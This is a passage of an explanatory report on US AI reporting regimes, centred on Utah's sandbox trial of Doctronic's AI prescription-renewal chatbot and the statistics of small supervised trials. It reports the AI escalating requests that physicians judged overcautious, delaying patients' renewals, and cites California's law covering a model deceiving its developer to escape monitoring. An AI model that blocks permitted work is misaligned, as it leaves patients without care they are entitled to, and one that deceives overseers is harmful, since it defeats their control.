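# What State AI Sandboxes, Impact Assessments and Incident Reports Show About Harm from Deployed AI

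## The three kinds of report and what makes them usable as data

US states and cities have begun to require companies and public agencies to report on the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or use. The requirements cover systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, tools that handle prescription refills and self-driving cars. Developers test systems before release, but tests catch only the failures someone thought to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use reveals others. Regulators need some way to learn about these failures.

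People cite three kinds of document as evidence of how much harm AI does. Companies file progress reports while they take part in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Developers and users write impact assessments, which set out what might go wrong with a system and what they plan to do about it. Someone files an incident report after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. The three provide very different evidence because the people who write them do so at different times and know different things.

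### Who files what, and when

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes specific rules for one product for a limited time, while supervising the company and requiring it to report. In Utah, the company signs a regulatory mitigation agreement with the state's AI office and the agency that already regulates its field. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires each agreement to specify the limits on use, the safeguards, the relief from the rules, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report so that the office can audit it. An initial trial can last up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

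Utah law ordinarily requires a doctor to issue prescriptions. Doctronic, a company that makes an AI tool for reviewing refill requests, obtained an agreement that lifted enforcement of professional licensing rules for one year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*. For health products like this one, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires monthly data, a fuller report and a public report each quarter, and an annual report by the end of the eleventh month. Texas's program is looser. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), a trial can run for 36 months, and the company reports quarterly to the state's Department of Information Resources.

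The developer or user of a system produces an impact assessment, usually before or during use, which sets out the expected risks and safeguards, so most of its content is prediction. California's privacy rules require businesses to carry out risk assessments of this type, but the state's privacy agency will not routinely see them. *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, explains that businesses must submit the number of assessments they did, an attestation and some contact details, and keep the assessments themselves. Colorado planned a wider duty in 2024, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect and that its replacement drops impact assessments. The new law relies instead on notices, technical documentation and a right to human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated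 Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

A bias audit is a type of impact assessment in which someone independent of the system's user tests whether the system selects or scores demographic groups at different rates. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain hiring software to get one every year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the city's law, describes how the employer hires the auditor and posts the result on its own website.

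Incident reports are written after the event, generally by the company that built or ran the system. The oldest large American scheme for automated systems is a federal one for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report the most severe crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly. California's SB 53 applies the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the law usually identifies by the computing power used to train them. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

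### One tool followed through all three

Suppose a vendor sells a state a tool that reads applicants' pay slips and works out whether a household qualifies for food aid. This example and its numbers are invented.

The state's benefits agency writes an impact assessment before launching the tool. In one entry, it warns that the tool might read a two-week pay slip as a weekly one, count the family's income as double what it is and recommend refusal. This entry describes a foreseen risk, since no family has applied yet. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. An assessment with forty entries may reflect either a dangerous tool or a careful agency.

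The tool next enters the sandbox. State rules require a caseworker to calculate each household's income, but the vendor's agreement relaxes this rule in one county on condition that a caseworker checks every result before a letter goes out. Over the first quarter, the tool handles 400 applications, and caseworkers correct the income figure in 12 of them. Those 12 are errors observed. The agreement rate, the share of the tool's decisions that a human reviewer would also have made, is 97% if each income figure counts as a decision. Agreement is weaker than accuracy because a case counts as a success when the tool and the caseworker make the same mistake. In nine of the 12 cases, the correction doesn't change the family's eligibility. The other three are near misses, in which the tool would have refused a family entitled to aid and the caseworker stopped it. The vendor's quarterly report can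 truthfully list 12 errors, three near misses and no harm.

After the trial, the state changes its rule, and the agency starts using the tool statewide without the check. The tool misreads a mother's pay slip, and she goes six weeks without food aid until she wins an appeal. Because harm has occurred, the agency files an incident report. A second family gets the same wrong letter, believes it and never appeals. That family is harmed too, but no one files a report.

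Under-reporting is the gap between the reportable events that happened and those that somebody reported, so an absence of reported harm does not show that no harm occurred. The sandbox report is accurate but has a related weakness. It found no harm in a county where a human checked everything, which is poor evidence about a tool that runs unchecked.

A bias audit of the same tool would instead compare approval rates between groups. If the tool recommends approval for 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) is 0.75. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that American employment practice uses as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The pay-slip fault might be affecting the second group more, or the groups might differ in income, and the ratio cannot distinguish between these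 explanations. A tool that wrongly refused many families would still score a perfect 1.0 if it approved both groups at the same rate.

Experts do not agree on what to call these events. Perset and Aranda use "incident" only for actual harm and call near misses "hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both near misses and harm events as incidents, and use "hazard" for a flaw in the system that comes before either. The cases of the three families whom the caseworkers rescued would therefore count as three incidents under Wei and Heim's scheme and none under Perset and Aranda's.

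### Six questions for any report

A report's usefulness as data depends on whether the rule defines the event, who detects it, whether there is a denominator, and whether anyone grades severity. It also depends on whether an investigator can establish the AI's part in the cause and whether an outsider can check the report. A document that falls short on several of these criteria can still be useful to the regulator who receives it, for example as a reason to open an investigation, but it cannot support a claim about how often AI does harm.

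Which events get counted depends on how an incident is defined. The European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" mainly to harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. California's law covers some events before anyone is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved the question of how to count incidents, such as whether the pay-slip fault refusing 200 families is one incident or 200.

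Older industries agree that near misses are worth studying. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international aviation rules, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework, which treats them as an input to risk management. A near miss can expose the same fault as an accident before that fault causes harm.

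The definition of a reportable incident can also change. In June 2025 NHTSA introduced a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of self-driving vehicles, so a fall in reported crashes after that month could come from the new threshold alone.

Many events go unreported because they are not detected. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer at once. With others, NHTSA warns, the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, so a company with better sensors may report more crashes than a company with worse ones. A ranking of manufacturers by raw count therefore partly reflects the quality of their telemetry. Automated monitoring also misses incidents in software. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. With the benefits tool, detection depends mainly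 on families who were refused, and they may not know that software had any part in the decision. Wei and Heim argue for taking reports from many sorts of people because knowledge of AI failures is scattered among developers, businesses and those affected.

The denominator is the amount of use in which a given number of failures occurred. Ten wrongful refusals are a rate of 1% if there were 1,000 applications, but 0.01% if there were 100,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has lacked denominators for medical devices for years. It receives several hundred thousand reports annually of suspected deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving devices, but it does not know how often people use each device or how many events go unreported. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the page that introduces the database, therefore warns readers not to use the reports to calculate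 rates or compare devices. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how many miles those vehicles cover.

New reporting schemes are repeating the omission. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields as an international standard, but none provides a denominator for calculating a rate. The closest is an optional field for "breadth of deployment", with bands that run from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries.

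Without severity grades, a late letter and a death would each count as one incident. Perset and colleagues make severity one of their seven compulsory fields, graded as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. Reporting deadlines often depend on severity too. The EU allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. However, grading each case separately can miss harm that builds up. Perset and Aranda observe that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and an agency that files each wrongful refusal as minor might never notice that it has refused thousands of people.

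Cause is the hardest of the six to establish. The mother's refusal could have resulted from the tool's misreading, a blurred scan, an out-of-date income limit or the agency's decision to drop the check. Perset and colleagues give the filer options that include direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error, but choosing the right one takes evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, find that public incident databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about the tools the system used that an investigator would need. Developers and deployers can collect this information about their own systems. A report showing only that an AI system was present does not establish that the system caused the harm. The FDA makes a similar point about devices, saying that cause and effect are especially hard to establish when nobody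 has verified the circumstances or examined the device.

The reports also differ in how far outsiders can check them. Utah posts copies of its signed agreements, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, so a reader can at least compare what a company promised to report with what it published. NHTSA releases its crash data for download, although companies can ask it to withhold the narrative of what happened. In New York City, employers judge for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may use no such software. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can sometimes confirm compliance but can never confirm non-compliance.

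Pressure to disclose can also make companies less candid. Wei and Heim looked at reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that few serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has reason to keep quiet. Whether a low count of reports is good news therefore depends partly on which purpose the scheme serves.

### The regimes side by side

The comparison below covers six regimes. Utah's regime dates from its first agreement, which was with ElizaChat, the maker of a mental-health app for young people. TechBuzz (2024) reported the agreement in December of that year.

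| | Utah sandbox | Texas sandbox | California privacy risk assessments | New York City bias audits | Federal crash order | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Regular reports under contract | Quarterly report | Assess risks; file a summary of assessments done | Yearly independent audit of hiring software | Report crashes within five days or monthly, by severity | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
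| **Recipient** | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Department of Information Resources | California Privacy Protection Agency | No central recipient; employer posts it | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| **What is public** | Signed agreements; quarterly public reports for health products | No public report in the statute; yearly report to the legislature | Assessments stay with the business | Audit report, on the employer's website | Data files, some fields withheld | Incident reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary to legislature and governor |
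| **First output** | First agreement, December 2024 | No date set; law in force January 2026 | First filings due April 2028 | Audits due from July 2023 | Crash reports from 2021 | First summary due from January 2027 |

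## Utah's AI sandbox and its prescription-renewal trials

In 2024, the Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's sandbox. The office signs each agreement with another agency, most often the state's Division of Professional Licensing, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies in any regulated field can apply, but most of the agreements so far concern health care. The trial of Doctronic's prescription tool is the best documented, so it shows most clearly what a sandbox report contains.

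### From proposal to annual report

An application starts with a conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages, in which the company describes its product, the rule blocking it and the likely benefit to people in Utah. Staff at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy score this proposal against a published rubric and meet the company to discuss it. An extended proposal, usually 20 to 50 pages, then covers the clinical scope, technology, rollout and subsequent monitoring. Staff read it before sending it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public-health experience. The office doesn't require a satisfactory answer to every rubric item and generally accepts a concrete commitment to build a safeguard later, so the reviewers may be assessing a product that isn't fully built.

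The company then gives the office its customer terms, privacy policy and insurance details, along with a demonstration or test version that staff try to break. If everyone agrees on terms, the parties sign the agreement, and the office posts it with a redacted copy of the extended proposal.

Health trials usually begin with a clinician checking every output before it reaches a patient, with less checking as the tool meets its benchmarks. The company meets with the office to review monthly data on performance and adverse events. The quarterly public report must give the current phase, the dates and results behind each change of phase, and a general description of the cases where a human reviewer disagreed with the AI. It must also compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other, which is sensible because doctors don't always agree about renewals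 either. But the report doesn't have to give the number of cases or the number of adverse events.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), known as H.B. 320, revised the scheme and took effect on May 6, 2026. The office must now audit each participant regularly during its agreement, though the bill doesn't set how often or require the office to publish its findings. The bill raised the limit on extensions from one to two. Courts, public schools and universities, and local governments can now enter agreements alongside the office, as state agencies already could. The bill also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and an agency tell a company how an existing rule applies to its product.

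However, H.B. 320 deleted the 2024 law's requirement that the office work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes. The office must still report the sandbox's findings and outcomes to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before November 30 each year, and it must now list the agreements it has signed.

### What Doctronic agreed to do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on October 23 and 24, 2025, though its heading still included the word "draft." The Utah Department of Commerce made the agreement public on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The department called the arrangement the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system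 legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The 12-month term began at signing, which left little more than nine months of actual use.

A patient first creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over. Otherwise, the chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

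The permitted list has 192 entries, which the state usually rounds to 190. It excludes controlled substances but is broader than the phrase "routine refills" might suggest. Alongside vitamin D and antihistamines, it includes antidepressants and blood thinners, and it initially included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce licensing rules for the AI itself, and it made a similar promise to any Doctronic physician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and never deals with the patient. The Division therefore won't enforce some of the main licensing standards for physicians in the situation the trial creates, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ describes the standards for professionals named in its agreements as "untouched". The standards remain law, and patients keep all their rights to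 sue.

The agreement set out three phases of physician review:

- In phase one, covering the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every AI decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyze the escalated cases every quarter and carry out a yearly review of the whole system.

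Under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision in phase two and a sample of at most 10% in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead gives the 10% sample for phase two. Physicians who review every decision afterwards will see a bad renewal late, but with a 10% sample, nobody will review nine out of ten bad renewals.

The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as the AI's approval rate and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no thresholds for passing. An outsider couldn't tell from it whether physicians agreeing with the AI 91% of the time is enough to move to the next phase.

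Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, how often the physician and the AI agreed, and what users complained about. The report includes a random sample of redacted cases. Doctronic must also report any adverse health outcome of which it "becomes aware", but it may not learn of some. If a patient bleeds on a renewed blood thinner and goes to an emergency room, for example, the agreement doesn't require the hospital to tell Doctronic. Before the chatbot starts on a request, users get a notice explaining how to complain to the state.

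### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the trial's first five months, and Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported the results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or about 66 of every 100 requests. The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests.

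| AI's decision | Physician's view | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious | 8.7 |

On this count the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85 of every 100 requests.

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The total could exceed 250 even though the trial was still in phase one, because Doctronic also needed the office's approval to move to the next phase. The office should know the figure, because the agreement requires Doctronic to send it the counts every month. Without the number of cases, a reader can't tell whether the 6.5 in the table represents three patients or 300.

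Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the AI had gathered, so the 91% measures how often the AI drew a reasonable conclusion from its own notes. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, it would be missing from the information that both the AI and the physician used.

The data sheet also gives a higher figure. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of the AI's recommended renewals at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. That raises the accepted renewals from 65.5 to about 69.8 per 100 requests, leaving about 2.2 that neither physician would approve as things stood. But the accounts describe a second review only for disputed cases, which can only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 65.5 undisputed renewals and objected to 9% of them, as the first physicians did with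 all the recommended renewals, about six more renewals per 100 requests would have drawn an objection.

The office drew a stronger conclusion in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. It didn't say how often reviewers agree with each other. The published percentages imply that second physicians overruled the first in roughly two-thirds of the disputed cases, but doctors were most likely to differ on those cases. A fair baseline would need two physicians to read the same random sample of requests without seeing each other's answers.

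If these figures roughly held in phase two, all 72 recommended renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, including the 6.5 that the first physician would have held back until, for example, a lab result arrived. Many of these would probably be harmless, and the office's slides describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. Still, asking for more information is easy before the drug goes out and much less useful afterwards.

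The overcautious escalations are a different sort of problem because they delay the patient's renewal. The office welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would change the system's decisions, so the agreement rate from the first five months would no longer apply. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warned more generally in *JAMA Health Forum* that once an institution has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

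### Evidence and objections from outside the company

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians on a published risk scale, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had only anecdotes about round-the-clock availability, support for several languages and convenience for pharmacists.

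The update also mentions a third-party adversarial test, in which outsiders deliberately tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the tool from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. The agreement rate, by contrast, mainly reflects how the tool treats people who answer honestly, because physicians reviewing ordinary requests would seldom encounter someone trying to trick it.

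The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on April 20 that it had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. Speaking personally, the board's chair, Alan Smith, later recalled the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it," in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. In the letter, the board's members also argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because someone must check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without those checks, they argued, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They recommended that the state suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion.

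The state refused a day later. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals.

That reply deals with phase one, when the unsupervised renewals the board feared had not yet begun. It doesn't settle whether the later phases would be safe, which the state was running the trial to find out. The consumer group Public Citizen made this its main complaint in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning of designs in which human review "becomes episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) and its Utah chapter urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards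 and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted AI systems to meet standards like the testing and training that doctors undergo, though he did not oppose AI prescribing as such.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered the clinical argument more fully in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6. Critics had pointed out that Doctronic doesn't see a patient's full health record, which can show failing kidneys, falling blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies dispensed. The office accepted this but replied that human prescribers often work without the full record too. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve queues of refill requests after limited review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and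 Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill on their own authority.

This is the best argument for the trial, but the office acknowledged its weaknesses. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Doctronic's chatbot can do neither, and up-to-date results matter most for long-term conditions. The office also had to consider the patients who get no renewal at all. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record their reasons if they decline.

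The memo seems inconsistent about lab monitoring. The office argued that full records were less necessary because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine lab monitoring. A few pages later, it asked for current lab results before Doctronic renews blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, both of which were on the list.

### What changed, and who prompted it

The state changed the trial several times in 2026 and didn't always give a reason. Some of the changes appear in the published documents only as proposals or as brief entries in the slides for the licensing board.

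| Change | Status | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide removed from the drug list | Done | Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards |
| Butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, removed | Done | No reason given |
| Screening for bleeding before each renewal of three blood thinners, with physician visits and lab tests | Proposed in May; slides mention clearer procedures for "certain drugs" | Members of the same boards |
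| Company's malpractice disclaimer deleted | Proposed in May; slides list updated terms | The office's reading of Doctronic's terms of service |
| Patients encouraged to share health records | Proposed in May; slides list improved requirements | Outside critics |
| Outside validation of Doctronic's data | Begun | No reason given |
| Phase two only after 250 renewals in each drug group | Done | No reason given |

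Before launch, several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list and recommended removing some of the riskier drugs. The state followed their advice, but flecainide was not among the drugs they had flagged. It came off only after members of the two boards criticized the list in public.

The same criticism led to the screening proposal. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office wanted the chatbot to ask patients about bruising, blood in the urine, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, use of drugs such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. If a patient answered yes to any question, the request would go to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.

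The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made in the trial. It said the proposal came from its own review, though Mello had also criticized the contract as unclear about who is responsible for an error that injures a patient. Participants must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and the office forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

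The new rule on drug groups may have the largest practical effect. Before the change, 250 renewals of any drugs on the list could move the whole list into phase two. The list has about 190 drugs, so that averages little more than one renewal per drug. Renewals of allergy tablets and statins could have moved blood thinners into phase two when physicians had reviewed hardly any blood thinner renewals. Now each group advances separately. If the groups match the nine drug classes on the list, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed renewals to move them all into phase two, and the less common groups could take a long time to get there.

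In the documents that explain or list these changes, the office doesn't trace any of them to a case or trend in Doctronic's monthly reports. The reports may have influenced the changes without anyone recording it, and the rule requiring more cases per group seems to have been written by someone who had seen how the early cases were distributed. But where the state does give an origin, it cites either the office's own reading of a contract or criticism from people outside the trial. Those critics worked mainly from the published agreement and drug list, so publishing the terms did more visible good in this trial than collecting the data.

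### The other agreements

Utah signed two agreements, with ElizaChat and Dentacor, before its agreement with Doctronic. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* says that schools can offer ElizaChat's mental-health app to teenagers and that Dentacor's tool helps diagnose specific dental conditions. GovTech reports that Utah made the Dentacor agreement in May and that officials receive regular data on safety and compliance from these companies. The office's FAQ and policy pages give no results from either trial.

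The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists the ElizaChat agreement among the office's achievements but reports no outcomes. The report, a set of slides, also proposes consumer protections and a safe harbor for developers of mental-health AI. The office wrote these proposals at about the time the ElizaChat trial began, so the trial's results can't have influenced them much. Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots in 2025, and according to the office's *Policy Work* page, its research and consultations helped shape that law. The only figure for harm in the slides, that about 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, came from outside the trial.

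In October 2026 the state approved three more trials (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and they have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Sandbox participants now include Legion Health and August AI, which both renew prescriptions; Nolla Health, which treats mild acne; and Expect Fitness, which provides the physical therapy. Intermountain and University of Utah Health also joined the wider program (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

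In its acne trial, Nolla's AI can diagnose a patient and recommend a first prescription. This goes further than Doctronic's AI, and the state has set stricter terms. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To leave this stage, the tool needs at least 95% agreement with physicians across hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women. Later sampling covers at least 10% of cases a month. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the tool then returns to full physician review. Without such a rule, a company would decide for itself whether to slow down after an injury. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, has no numerical pass mark and no 24-hour deadline.

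This work takes staff. In its slides, the office asked the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. At the time, the office was also legally required to audit every active trial.

### The position in December 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one in the fall. In July the company had expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News. On November 4, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. Ten months after announcing a trial of autonomous prescribing, Utah therefore had no results from renewals that its AI had issued without a practitioner's authorization. The drug-group rule probably contributed to the slower pace, though neither the state nor the company has confirmed this.

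The original agreement expired in late October. The office stressed in its FAQ that the trial could not continue without a decision, and H.B. 320 requires the office to grant or refuse an extension before the current term ends. Tanner's report was written after the agreement expired, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) also described the trial as running under its agreement on December 1. So the office has almost certainly granted an extension, but neither account gives its length or conditions.

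The independent review has started, but the office's FAQ reports no findings from it. So far, every published agreement rate for Doctronic is based on the judgment of the company's own physicians. The office was also due to send the legislature its 2026 annual report before November 30, but it is unclear whether it did so on time. Its policy page promises that the findings on health-care AI will go to the committee this year, but doesn't include any of them. The annual report would be the natural place to publish the missing number of cases.

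Meanwhile the office has begun drafting permanent rules. On November 24 it posted a draft bill on clinical AI for the 2027 session, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger, and invited comments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft has three classes of system. An assistive tool takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive tool acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous tool diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". The draft defines that term as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it.

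The draft also lists practices that don't qualify as meaningful review, including checking only a sample of outputs, checking outputs after they have reached the patient, and giving a clinician too many outputs or too little time to judge them. If a tool acts before a clinician does, whoever controls the system could be sued for malpractice like a health care provider, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability. For every AI tool they run, hospitals would have to record who is told when it fails.

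By this definition, Doctronic's phases two and three involve no meaningful review, because physicians would check renewals only afterwards, and eventually only a sample of them. The draft would allow such tools in Utah only inside the sandbox, where an agreement can last at most three years, including both extensions. So even a successful trial would not give Doctronic permanent permission to renew prescriptions unsupervised, unless the legislature changes the draft or passes another law.

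## How much a small supervised trial can reveal

In Doctronic's trial, physicians switch to checking samples after 1,250 patients. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs in the same sandbox, makes the same switch after 1,250 requests. Whether 1,250 cases are enough depends on how rare the failure is. A trial of this size will almost certainly include a fault that affects one case in 50, but probably not one that affects one in 10,000.

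### What a clean record means

Suppose a trial handles 250 renewals and no patient comes to serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could easily be above zero. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 500, there is about a 61% chance that a trial of 250 renewals would show no serious harm.

To find out how dangerous the tool could be, call the true chance of serious harm in each case p. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n cases go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now raise p until a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

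(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a trial of 250 cases records no harmful events, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is 1.2%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such trials would record at least one event.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. For 1,250 cases it gives 0.24%, which would mean 240 serious events a year if the tool later handled 100,000 renewals a year.

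The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, so it shouldn't be used as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the data with what they already know, such as how often similar drugs hurt people. Formulas that assume no prior knowledge can disagree. After 250 cases without harm, two standard ones give average estimates of 0.4% and 0.2%.

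*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits also exaggerates the risk. If nine groups of drugs each have 250 clean cases, the limit for each group is 1.2%, but the limit for all 2,250 cases together is only 0.13%. Someone worried about blood thinners should still use the 1.2% limit, because clean renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence about the risk of bleeding.

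The formula also assumes that cases are independent and that someone notices every event, and neither assumption is safe here. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 renewals come from 125 patients, and the danger depends on something about the patient, such as failing kidneys, the limit is closer to 3/125, or 2.4%. Missed events can raise the limit even more. If the company hears about only one serious injury in ten, having no reported injuries in 1,250 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%, instead of 0.24%.

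### The chance of meeting a rare event

The same reasoning applies before a trial starts. If a failure occurs with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True frequency of the failure | Chance of meeting it in 250 cases | Chance of meeting it in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
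| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

A trial needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one 1-in-1,000 event, and about 30,000 cases for a 1-in-10,000 event. Seeing an event once doesn't establish its rate, because a single event in 1,250 cases could be bad luck.

### Legion's pass marks

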